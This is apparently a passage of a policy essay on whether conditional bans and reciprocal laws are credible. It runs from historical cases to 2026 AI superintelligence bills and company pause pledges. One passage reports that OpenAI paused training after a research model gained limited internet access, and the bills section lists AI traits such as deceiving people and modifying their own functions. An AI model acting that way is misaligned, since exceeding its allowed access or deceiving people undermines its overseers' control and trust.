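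The best evidence for a norm against testing would be a president who refused to test after the laboratories said that a weapon could not be trusted without an explosion. No president has had to weigh the norm against such a strong technical case. Presidents probably refrained mainly because they had little need to test, and partly because they feared Russian and Chinese tests. Some former officials thought testing would have other benefits, such as putting pressure on Russia and China in negotiations, but until 2025 no president acted on those arguments.

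This resembles the case in the halt game where T is 2 and a state prefers mutual restraint even without a penalty. The moratorium is therefore encouraging evidence about restraint that is in a country's interest, but it provides little evidence about a promise to give up a prize as large as superintelligence.

### How the two bans compare

| | Anti-satellite ban | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it prohibited | Tests against objects in space | Underground nuclear tests |
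| Whose test would release the United States | The Soviet Union's | Any foreign state's |
| Who decided whether the condition was met | The president, by certifying it to Congress | Nobody named in the clause |
| How long it lasted | One year at a time | Until the first foreign test |
| How it ended | Congress did not renew it, although Moscow was complying | India tested in 1998 |
| What the United States did next | Planned other weapons, but had none ready to test | Continued not to test |

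The anti-satellite ban constrained the government more than the nuclear law did while it lasted. The president and the Air Force wanted to test and had target satellites in orbit, but could not use them. The government had less reason to test nuclear weapons once it had found other ways to maintain them. A foreign government that judged the two laws by how long American restraint lasted would have given the nuclear clause credit for decades when the clause was no longer what prevented testing.

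The nuclear case also shows that a release condition doesn't amount to a threat to resume testing. The clause permitted the United States to test after 1998 but did not require it to, so a rival thinking of breaking its own ban would still have to guess whether the United States would test. Similarly, the Soviet Union said in 1985 that an American test would release it from its pledge, but it kept the pledge anyway.

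### Whether either law changed what other countries did

The American ban on anti-satellite tests did not start the Soviet pause in testing, and nothing in the timing suggests that it prolonged the pause. Moscow stopped testing more than three years before Congress passed the ban. It did not resume when the United States destroyed a satellite, while the ban was in force, or after the ban lapsed.

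It might still have done so. The Air Force had scheduled several tests for 1986, and Novosti's warning that April suggests Moscow might have tolerated one American interception but not a series. The period after 1988 can't settle the question, because the United States then had no weapon ready to test in space.

In a roughly comparable case, Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration refused, and the pause ended after 18 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*. The Soviet pause in anti-satellite testing, which Congress matched, lasted, as one would expect if American restraint mattered to Moscow. But the difference could also be because the Soviet Union already had a working anti-satellite weapon, whereas it may still have wanted nuclear tests to develop new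 warheads.

The White House's 1987 paper unintentionally supports the view that the ban worked. In it, the White House predicted that the Soviet Union would refrain from testing as long as this served its purposes "by tying our hands". If that was right, the release condition worked, because Moscow knew that a single Soviet test would allow the United States to test too. But the paper offers no evidence about Soviet motives, and Moscow had also refrained from testing when no such ban existed.

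Weapons development is a better test of whether Moscow relied on the ban, because the Soviet Union could continue it without breaking its pledge. Podvig (2013) used Soviet documents to trace Kontakt, an anti-satellite missile designed to be launched from aircraft. Moscow approved it two weeks after the second American missile test of 1984, in direct response to the American program. Work continued after Congress banned American tests, until at least 1989 or 1990, though Podvig found no evidence that the missile reached flight tests. His documents are better evidence than the assessment of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had seen no evidence that the Soviet Union seriously pursued such a missile.

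Moscow had good reasons to continue Kontakt. The American ban lasted only a year at a time, the president opposed it, and the Air Force was still working on its missile until 1988. But distrust of the ban may not have been the main reason. Podvig describes a Soviet defence industry that promoted its projects by pointing to similar American ones and gave little thought to whether its own would destabilise the strategic balance. An American law could have changed that industry's plans only if Soviet leaders had chosen to intervene. Gorbachev intervened in 1987, after a failed attempt to launch a test platform for a space "battle station". The Union of Concerned Scientists says he had learned of the project only shortly before the launch and refused to fund it further afterwards.

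Soviet records of why the leadership kept its moratorium would be more informative than the dates. If Soviet leaders considered resuming tests in 1986 and decided against it because Congress had stopped American tests, that would be strong evidence that the law worked. If they discussed only the cost of tests or the limits of their ageing weapon, the law probably made little difference.

There is less reason to think that the nuclear clause changed other countries' behaviour. It did not deter India, Pakistan or North Korea from testing. The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990, two years before Congress acted, and China held its last acknowledged test in July 1996, as negotiations on the test ban treaty were ending. Neither Russia nor China openly resumed testing when the American ban lifted in 1998, so their restraint evidently did not depend on the statute.

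Foreign restraint may still depend on what the United States does. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia would "respond in kind" if others tested. If the United States conducted a nuclear test and Russia and China then resumed testing after decades without an acknowledged explosion, it would probably mean that American restraint had helped hold them back. The inference would be weaker if satellite images showed that they had been preparing to test before the American test.

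## Trade, climate and electoral laws conditioned on what others do

The two weapons-testing bans had release conditions, while most of the five well-known laws and offers in this section had start conditions. These five cases show how other governments responded and whether the governments that made the promises kept them.

### Shipping duties after 1815

In the early nineteenth century the United States charged foreign ships more than American ones to enter its ports, and charged more for the goods they brought in. Other countries did the same to American ships. In March 1815 the U.S. Congress passed *An Act to repeal so much of the several acts imposing duties*, which offered to end the extra charges on any nation's ships carrying that nation's own products "whenever the President of the United States shall be satisfied" that the nation had abolished its own extra charges against Americans.

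Britain agreed within four months, signing a convention on 3 July 1815 that equalised duties between the United States and British territory in Europe. American customs officers kept charging some British ships the old rates, and in 1818 Congress passed *An Act to authorize the Secretary of the Treasury to repay*, which ordered refunds for a period starting on the day of the convention. Between 1818 and 1821 President Monroe issued separate proclamations in favour of smaller trading states: Bremen, Hamburg, Lübeck, Norway and Oldenburg.

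In 1824 Congress passed *An Act concerning discriminating duties of tonnage and impost*, which suspended the extra charges for nine named states, including Russia, Prussia and the Netherlands, for as long as they treated American ships equally in their European ports. If one of them discriminated again, the suspension would end "from that time" and the old American duties would apply again to that state alone. The president could add other nations by proclamation.

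The same approach failed in Britain's Caribbean and North American colonies, which the 1815 convention did not cover. Under an 1823 law, the United States would keep its extra charges on British ships from colonial ports until Britain proved that it treated American trade equally there. Congress wanted the colonies to charge American goods no more than goods from anywhere else, including the rest of the British Empire. Britain refused to give up preferences for its own empire and closed the colonial ports to American ships in 1826. The United States retaliated in 1827, and the trade reopened only in 1830, after Washington dropped the demand.

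When the condition required only equal treatment of ships, both sides had little to gain by cheating. A port can't secretly overcharge foreign captains, because the captains have to pay the bill and will complain to their consul. In the original halt game, a country that cheated on a ten-year arrangement and faced a response after three months would get a payoff of 1.1, compared with 3 for complying. American shipowners also wanted equal access to foreign ports, so they had a financial reason to defend the law at home.

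Later disputes were often about what a reciprocal promise covered. In the middle of the century, Justice Wayne wrote the Supreme Court's opinion on whether Portuguese ships qualified for an exemption from duty on coffee and tea. Congress had limited the exemption to American ships and those "entitled by reciprocal treaties".

The effect of the 1815 law is harder to judge. Britain might have signed its convention anyway, since Britain and the United States were major markets for each other. The small states are better evidence because they had little power to extract a concession from Washington, yet got one by meeting published terms.

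### Napoleon accepts an offer

Five years earlier, Congress had made a conditional offer to both Britain and France, which were at war and each seizing American ships that traded with the other. The United States had responded by cutting off its own trade, which hurt its merchants badly. According to NCpedia's *Macon's Bill Number Two*, Congress wanted a policy that would shift the burden of retaliation from Americans to the British and French.

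The encyclopedia entry *Macon's Bill No. 2* explains that the law of 1 May 1810 reopened American trade with the whole world. If Britain or France changed its decrees by 3 March 1811 so that they would "cease to violate the neutral commerce of the United States", the president was to declare this by proclamation. The other country would then have three months to change its own decrees. If it didn't, the earlier trade restrictions would revive against that country alone.

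The offer gave France more reason to accept than Britain. The British navy controlled the Atlantic, so reopened trade already suited Britain. France gained little from that trade but would gain a lot if the Americans stopped trading with Britain.

On 5 August 1810 Napoleon's foreign minister, the Duke of Cadore, wrote to the American minister in Paris that France had revoked its decrees and that they would have no effect after 1 November. The revocation was on the understanding that Britain would withdraw its own orders or that the Americans would make Britain respect their rights. France's acceptance of the conditional offer was therefore itself conditional. On the same day, Napoleon secretly ordered the confiscation of American ships and cargoes that France had already seized.

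President Madison treated the letter as a real revocation. In *Proclamation—Suspension of Prohibition of Trade with France*, dated 2 November 1810, he declared that the French decrees had ceased to have effect on 1 November. News took weeks to cross the Atlantic, so he could not have known what French officials were doing that day. The proclamation is based on what France had "officially made known" to the American government.

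French officials continued to seize and hold American ships. Britain said that France had not really revoked anything and kept its own orders in force. In March 1811 Congress confirmed the ban on British imports. In *History of the United States of America*, Henry Adams titled two chapters on the period "Government by Proclamation" and "Napoleon's Delays".

In May 1812 the French government finally produced a repeal decree dated April 1811. Historians generally think it had backdated the decree. Britain cited the decree when it withdrew its orders on 23 June 1812. The United States had declared war on Britain five days earlier, and neither government knew what the other had done. The law was one of several causes of the war. Britain also forced sailors from American ships into its navy, and many Americans blamed Britain for violence on the western frontier.

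The American promise was credible. Congress had said it would punish whichever country held out, and it did. But France could appear to meet the law's condition by sending a letter. If the law had required French ports to release American ships for several months before any proclamation, Madison would have had to wait for evidence that France had complied.

Madison also had a reason to accept weak evidence. Reopening trade had left him with no leverage over Britain, and a finding in France's favour gave him some. The Halt Act could create a similar incentive if it imposed sanctions on any rival that refused to halt. Country B could announce a halt but continue in secret, leaving A in a trade war with Country C. A government in A that already wanted to confront C might not look closely at B's announcement.

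### The bargain Canadian voters refused

In January 1911, President William Howard Taft's administration and Wilfrid Laurier's Liberal government in Canada agreed to remove or lower duties on each other's farm products and some manufactured goods. They chose to do this through matching laws instead of a treaty. Taft had to call a special session of Congress to pass the American law, which he signed in July.

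The main tariff cuts would apply only once the president had satisfactory evidence that Canada's parliament had made the cuts listed in the agreement. A separate section, which took effect immediately, let in wood pulp and paper free of duty if Canada had not restricted exports of the wood or paper. This section pleased American newspaper publishers.

Laurier had a majority in parliament, but the Conservatives obstructed the bill, so he called an election for 21 September, which Robert Borden's Conservatives won. Canadian manufacturers and railways feared American competition, and many voters feared that closer trade would end in annexation. Champ Clark, who became Speaker of the American House that spring, had given them reason to fear it by saying he hoped to see the American flag fly over all of British North America.

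Congress left its law on the books, but the main tariff cuts never took effect, so the United States had nothing to gain by withdrawing the offer. The law's survival is therefore no evidence that Congress would have kept the bargain.

Many Canadians worried that if the United States kept its word, their economy would come to depend on American customers. This worry was a bigger obstacle than doubts that it would. B's government might have similar worries about the Halt Act if mutual inspections or shared computing facilities made B dependent on A.

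A narrower offer later succeeded. The 1913 US tariff admitted wheat duty-free from any country that charged no duty on American wheat. Borden's government, which had come to power by opposing reciprocity, removed Canada's wheat duties in 1917, meeting the condition. Western farmers had long wanted free access to the American market, and Canada could accept free trade in wheat without the rest of the 1911 agreement.

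### Europe's extra ten points

In March 2007 the leaders of the European Union promised to cut emissions to 20 percent below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to raise the cut to 30 percent if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed "adequately", according to their responsibilities and capabilities.

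In 2009 the Union wrote the 20 percent target into binding laws, which included the 30 percent offer only as a procedure. If the Union signed an international agreement requiring cuts of more than 20 percent, the European Commission, its executive body, would have three months to report on what was needed and could then propose new legislation. Member governments and the European Parliament would still have had to pass it. The laws therefore scheduled a decision on deeper cuts but did not commit the Union to a 30 percent cut.

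Other countries made pledges around the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, but the conference produced no binding treaty. The United States offered to cut its emissions by about 17 percent from their 2005 level, subject to legislation that then failed in the Senate. China offered to reduce its emissions per unit of economic output, so its total emissions could still grow. The European Union repeated its conditional offer in 2010 and never raised its 2020 target to 30 percent.

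The word "comparable" left almost any response open to dispute. The American offer was a cut of about 4 percent from 1990 levels, far below Europe's unconditional target of 20 percent. Measured from 2005, however, the American cut was 17 percent and Europe's was about 14. Negotiators on each side could therefore use the same emissions records to claim that they were offering more than the other.

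The recession after 2008 also changed the value of the offer. The Commission estimated in 2010 that reaching 20 percent would cost €48 billion a year by 2020, down from an earlier estimate of €70 billion, and that reaching 30 percent would cost €81 billion. Environment ministers from Britain, France and Germany argued for adopting the higher target without waiting for other countries, while Poland and much of heavy industry resisted. The imprecise condition helped opponents, because they could always say that other countries had not done enough.

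A clearer condition might not have persuaded other countries either. *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* found that one emitter's cuts save the others little, and in surveys by Aklin and colleagues, conditional pledges did little to change foreign opinion.

In 2020 the Union's emissions were about 31 percent below the 1990 level, partly because of the pandemic. Europe had made roughly the cut it had offered, although its condition had never been met. In 2014 its leaders had set a target of at least 40 percent for 2030 without that condition. Foreign governments that had expected Europe to keep cutting for its own reasons were right, and they would have had little reason to offer anything in return for the extra ten percentage points.

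### The popular vote compact

The Electoral College chooses the American president, and nearly every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate who wins there. A candidate can therefore become president with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent, as George W. Bush did in 2000 and Donald Trump did in 2016. Ballotpedia's *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact* describes a 2001 proposal by the law professors Akhil and Vikram Amar for state laws that would give a state's electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote "if and only if" enough other states did the same.

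The compact that followed in 2006 takes effect when states with a majority of the electoral votes (270 of 538) have enacted it "in substantially the same form" and those enactments are in effect. This condition appears in Vermont's enacted version, the Vermont General Assembly's *Agreement Among the States to Elect the President by National Popular Vote*. Each state's enactment can be in effect as state law before the compact itself operates, which avoids the deadlock that can stop two conditional bans from ever starting. Heitzig and colleagues modelled their climate mechanism on this compact.

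Maryland was the first state to join the compact, in 2007. Virginia joined in April 2026, bringing the total to 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes. *Is this the end of the Electoral College?* (Kaback, 2026) reports the same total as of 4 December 2026. The campaign group National Popular Vote (2026) says the compact is 48 votes short of taking effect.

After the elections of November 2026, the compact could now gain the votes it lacks. Democrats won full control of government in Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, whose 61 votes could bring the total to 283 (Pantazi, 2026, *Democrats' midterm gains could sideline Electoral College by 2028*). The governors of Pennsylvania and Wisconsin have expressed support, but Arizona's governor declined to say whether she favours joining (Associated Press, 2026, *Democrats have gained control in more states*).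 A Democratic governor of Nevada vetoed the compact in 2019 because he thought it would reduce his state's influence, and Michigan failed to pass it when Democrats last controlled its government.

With Pennsylvania, Wisconsin, Arizona and Nevada, the compact would have 268 votes, two short of the 270 it needs, although the Associated Press report also says that any two of Michigan, Arizona and Nevada would be enough if Pennsylvania and Wisconsin joined. The compact can't reach 270 with these five states unless both Pennsylvania and Michigan join.

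No state has left the National Popular Vote compact in almost twenty years. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Popular Vote (NPV) Initiative* counted six states where legislators had introduced repeal bills by 2019, all without success. Opponents in Colorado forced a referendum in 2020, and 52 percent of voters chose to stay. A later repeal bill there, the Colorado General Assembly's *Repeal National Popular Vote Compact* (2025), also failed.

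Maine came closest to leaving the National Popular Vote Compact. Its legislature narrowly voted to join in 2024, and the next year its House voted 76 to 71 to withdraw. The Senate rejected the bill 18 to 16, as Bangor Daily News' *Maine Senate defeats effort to pull state out of national popular vote* (2025) reported. The next day, a Senate motion to side with the House failed 17 to 18, according to the roll call for Maine Senate's *An Act to Withdraw from the National Popular Vote Compact* (2025).

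This record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because membership has not yet required anything of the member states. An opinion article from the Daily Caller News Foundation, which opposes the compact, argues that many early supporters treated it more like a resolution expressing dislike of the Electoral College than a policy to examine closely. The account is partisan, but it fits the incentives. In 2024, Trump won the most votes nationwide, while Kamala Harris carried every state that had joined. Had the compact been in effect, keeping the promise would have required those mostly Democratic states to give all their electors to Trump.

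The drafters anticipated this temptation. A state may withdraw at any time, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term has no effect until the next president or vice president has qualified for office. Presidential terms end on 20 January, so the restriction starts on 20 July. The text published by National Popular Vote provides that the compact governs an election only if it is in effect in enough states on that date. A state that wants to leave must therefore withdraw before it knows who will win, and the other states have time to return to their old rules if the remaining members hold fewer than 270 electoral votes.

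John Samples of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has suggested that a legislature could repeal the National Popular Vote compact after seeing the November election result. National Popular Vote's *Myth about Withdrawing from the Compact* answers that such a repeal would come too late to affect that election. The group argues that the compact is a contract between states, which the Constitution forbids them to impair. Critics reply that no legislature can give up its constitutional power over how the state chooses electors. *The National Popular Vote Compact Just Signed by Abigail Spanberger*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, makes this argument, relying on the 1892 Supreme Court case *McPherson v. Blacker*.

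No court has settled the question. The law professor Derek Muller argues that the whole compact is unconstitutional without the consent of Congress, which it does not have. If a court agreed, the limit on withdrawal would fall with the rest of the compact. Still, American states share a court that could make one of them keep its commitment. Countries A and B have no such court, so a similar notice period in the Halt Act would depend on A's own courts and on how quickly B could respond.

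### How the five cases compare

| Law or offer | Precision of the condition | Visibility of compliance | Temptation to break the promise | Domestic interest in keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping duties, 1815 | High for equal duties | High, since merchants paid the charges | Small, because others could retaliate quickly | Strong among shipowners |
| Macon's Bill No. 2, 1810 | Low, and a letter could appear to satisfy it | Poor, with news weeks old | Small for the United States, large for France | Madison wanted leverage over Britain |
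| Canadian trade, 1911 | High, with listed tariff cuts | High | Untested | Mixed, with publishers in favour and many farmers opposed |
| EU emissions offer, 2007 | Low, because "comparable" had no agreed measure | High for emissions, low for comparability | Untested | Divided between member governments |
| Popular vote compact, 2006 | High, at 270 votes | High for membership | Untested, but potentially large after an election | Depends on which party expects to gain |

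Like the six repeal cases, these five are too few to show which feature matters most, and they may be unrepresentative because histories rarely record conditional offers that no foreign government noticed. The cases also differ in many other ways. The shipping law combined precise wording, visible compliance and low temptation, so its success can't be credited to any one of them alone.

The two vague conditions failed in opposite ways. Madison found his condition met on the strength of a letter, while the European Union never found that others had done enough. In each case, the vague wording let the author's preferences influence the answer. B should therefore ask what A's government would like to find, as well as what the Halt Act requires it to find. Precise terms don't guarantee success either, since Canadian voters understood the 1911 bargain well enough and rejected it.

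Being able to see whether a country complies seems to help most when the other side can also respond quickly. In 1811 Britain and the United States could both see that French officials were still seizing American ships, but the American government had already committed itself to a different account of the facts. In the shipping trade, a port that raised its charges would soon face higher charges abroad, under a rule Congress had written in advance.

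The largest gap in the evidence is that none of the five cases shows a conditional law holding back lawmakers who badly wanted to break it. Only the American promises of 1810 and 1815 took full effect, and both times the government wanted to do what it had promised. The Canadian and European conditions were never met, and the popular vote compact has not started. If the compact reaches 270 electoral votes, an election in which its members' voters and the national majority choose different candidates would test it, though the member states share a court, which rival countries lack.

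A fairer sample would start with every reciprocal clause in a country's laws, including those that no foreign government ever answered, and trace what happened to each. Starr's survey of state licensing laws came close to this, but the stakes were too low to show how governments behave when they could gain a lot by breaking a promise.

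## AI halt bills and conditional pledges so far

Legislators have begun to draft laws with stakes as high as those of the hypothetical Halt Act. Three bills from 2026, two American and one British, would ban superintelligence or slow the work that could lead to it. None of them is law, and none makes the halt depend on what other countries do. One of the American bills does include a condition about foreign conduct, but only in its rule on chip exports.

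### The data-centre moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law. They could still train AI in their existing data centres, so the bill would limit growth in computing power without forbidding superintelligence.

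The moratorium would end only after Congress had passed a list of safeguards in one or more laws, one of which "expressly terminates" it. The safeguards include requiring the government to approve AI products before release and ensuring that the industry's wealth benefits workers. They would also prevent new data centres from raising consumers' electricity bills and let local communities reject the centres. No event abroad would end the moratorium. A later Congress could still end it without passing any of the safeguards, because courts give little force to clauses in a law that dictate how a later one must undo it.

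The export rule does depend on other countries' laws. The commerce secretary would have to ban sales of chips, computers and networking equipment for large-scale AI to any country without laws "comparable" to the safeguards on the list. A foreign government could escape the ban by passing such laws, without negotiating a treaty, much as small trading states escaped American shipping duties after 1815.

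But foreign governments would have to match the safeguards, not the moratorium. A country that banned superintelligence might fail the test because it did not require union jobs in data centres. The rule could also supply more computing power to a country without a moratorium of its own, since any country that adopted all the safeguards could import American chips and build as many data centres as it liked.

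The bill uses the word "comparable", which also made Europe's climate offer easy to dispute. The bill sets out no procedure for comparing laws, and officials would have to compare foreign statutes with American safeguards that Congress might not yet have passed.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a matching bill in the House on 24 June. The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

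### The American superintelligence ban

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released it on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says they introduced it on 23 September. The bill had no number that afternoon, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

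The bill would permanently ban AI that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also place a temporary pause on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

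Neither the ban nor the pause has a reciprocity clause. The ban has no end, and Stan reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This would give the executive considerable control over the pause's length. A president could shorten it by filling the department quickly and issuing lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

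The department would have to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar also lists export controls as part of American policy. But neither the ban nor the pause would lapse if other countries refused to join, so they could benefit from American restraint without offering anything in return.

The scope of the ban is also in dispute. Besides superintelligence, it covers systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. If so, the law would take away products people rely on, and those people would want it repealed from the first day. Officials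 would be tempted to interpret the definition narrowly, and B would struggle to tell a reasonable interpretation from a breach.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Both American bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

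### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it as a ten-minute-rule motion, which lets a member propose a new law in a short speech. Such bills rarely pass without government support. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that this one would not get it, although ministers were considering narrower measures.

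ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted the *UK ASI Draft Bill*, which presents a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It would be a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly, or to work on AI that carries out much of AI research with little human direction. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

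The ban would take effect three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did. The home secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban with inspections and hold or co-host a ministerial meeting on it every six months. The government would also need plans for what to do if someone abroad was building superintelligence. In the draft, these plans cover only Britain's defences, public communication and coordination with other governments, with no release condition that would let Britain resume development.

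The draft also binds the Crown, so a secret government project would be illegal too. That should reassure foreign governments more than a ban on private companies alone. But work done wholly abroad would not be an offence, so a company could move its research. This is a serious gap for a country where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

Britain's promise might be easier to believe than America's because Britain is less likely to win a race. In the earlier example with a prize of 50, Britain would keep its ban without any penalty if its chance of winning were below about 4 percent. But a halt by a country that probably wouldn't win gives the countries in the lead little reason to stop. Sobel hopes for diplomatic influence instead, and wants AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

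### What company leaders have said

Some heads of AI companies have made the kind of conditional offer that the bills leave out. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. In February Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, strongly supported attempting a slowdown that other countries would join. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) cites both statements, and the data-centre bill repeats them in its findings. The sponsors used this conditional support to argue for a moratorium that does not depend on what other countries do.

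The two statements are close to cheap talk. Neither man said which countries or companies had to join, what they had to stop, or who would check. A company that wanted to win could make the same offer, because it would like its competitors to pause. Until the condition is met, nobody can tell whether the speaker meant the offer.

Such an offer is even less likely to take effect when it depends on several participants. Suppose each company would rather pause than race alone, as in the halt game with T = 2, and a pause works only if five other developers all join. If the five decide independently and are equally likely to join, a company should pause only if it thinks each is at least 87 percent likely to join. Hassabis was right to ask for knowledge that others had paused, because a promise from each would not be enough.

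More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter doesn't commit any company to slowing down. If the tools helped countries detect cheating sooner, they would reduce the temptation to cheat.

In November Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and to let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping regulation for its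 own benefit.

A short wait would limit what the United States risked if China kept going, much as Schelling's small contributions limit the loss from any one broken promise. But a short wait would be a much smaller promise than a halt, so a rival would gain less by believing it.

### How companies rewrote their pause pledges

Companies have already revised promises to stop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists three of them. In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, hold back new releases, or both if its safeguards fell behind. In 2025, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if they could not make a system safe enough.

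Anthropic replaced its pledge in February 2026. TIME reported that the company would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also cited slow government action. In effect, Anthropic added a release condition that depended on its own judgement of whether it was leading.

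OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI still promised to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but it allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

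These changes brought criticism, but neither company had to pay anyone or ask an outsider's permission. There is no public evidence that either lost many customers or investors as a result. By this measure the revocation cost was low, although the companies may lose more later if governments and customers give less weight to their next promises.

A company can still stop when it sees a danger to itself. Sanders's office said in early September that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to back up its words. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had announced a two-week pause of some training in August. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI did not wait for competitors to join. But it gave up little by pausing for eleven days to fix a known problem, so the pause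 doesn't show that the company would stay halted for years while a rival advanced.

Legislatures are harder to persuade than a company's management, because a repeal has to pass several public votes. But any legislator who wanted to end a halt could give the same reason Anthropic gave. That reason would be more persuasive against an unconditional ban than against a conditional one, because an unconditional ban keeps a country halted even when its rivals race.

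### The objection about China

The usual objection to an American halt is that it would give China the lead. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would stay ahead, Roll Call reported. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Some people who favour strong regulation have also objected, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who sees arguments for a temporary pause but opposed a "permanent, unilateral ban" in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026).

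The objection is correct in the original halt game, because an unconditional halt by A gives B a reason to race. Sanders answers that nobody should speed up on the way to a cliff. That works if A thinks superintelligence would be equally disastrous whoever built it, because then being first has no value. It doesn't persuade someone who thinks the winner could control the technology, and it doesn't stop B from racing.

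Neither American bill contains a release condition, which would be a better answer to the risk of falling behind. Supporters can point instead to export controls. Sanders's office said the data-centre bill would "stop a global race" by denying American computing hardware to countries without safeguards.

Export controls could have a similar effect to a release condition if they made racing unattractive. Suppose losing access to American hardware reduces B's gain from racing alone from 5 to 5 - x. B gets 3 by halting, so it halts if x is above 2. If the gain from racing alone is 50 instead of 5, x has to be above 47. A hardware ban might delay B by years without reducing its gain that much, and x would shrink as B built more of its own chips.

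The new rule would only partly affect China, because the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips there since 2022. It would mostly affect countries that can still buy the chips freely, including American allies. It also covers only hardware transfers, so a Chinese company could try to rent computing power over the internet. Because the rule requires safeguards rather than a halt, China could comply while still racing to build more advanced AI.

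The Chinese government is not known to have responded publicly to any of the three bills. It has supported international cooperation in general terms, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, but that is very different from agreeing to stop. President Xi Jinping was visiting Washington the week Sanders and Casar released their bill, and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a narrower agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

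Beijing would also have to consider who would enforce an American ban. A president who says that winning superintelligence decides everything has told other governments that T is very large. Even if Congress passed the ban over his objections, he could delay enforcing it, as he did with the TikTok law.

### What the bills would make repeal cost

Most of the penalties in the three bills fall on companies and researchers, and the penalties would end if the law were repealed. None of the bills requires the government to deposit assets, pay anyone if the legislature repeals the ban, or make a binding declaration to other states.

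| Bill | What ends the restraint | What depends on other countries | What might discourage repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Domestic safeguards and an express termination | Access to American computing hardware | Time lost on construction, and local opposition to data centres |
| American superintelligence ban | Nothing for the ban; a working department and rules for the pause | Nothing | Officials and voters who support the ban |
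| British superintelligence ban | Nothing | Nothing | Voters, and embarrassment in treaty talks |

The data-centre moratorium would create the largest practical obstacle to resuming. If Congress repealed it after five years, companies would still need time to build the data centres they had not built during the moratorium, and B could watch the construction by satellite, which would give it some warning. But companies could use their existing data centres immediately, and better algorithms might let them do more with the same hardware.

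The moratorium could also draw on existing public opposition. More than 100 American communities had enacted their own moratoriums by March 2026, and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office. Many opponents are worried about electricity bills and their local environment. Congress could address both concerns and still let construction resume, just as Australia's government repealed the carbon price while households kept their tax cuts. Chip makers would have a strong reason to lobby for repeal, since the bill would reduce their sales at home and abroad.

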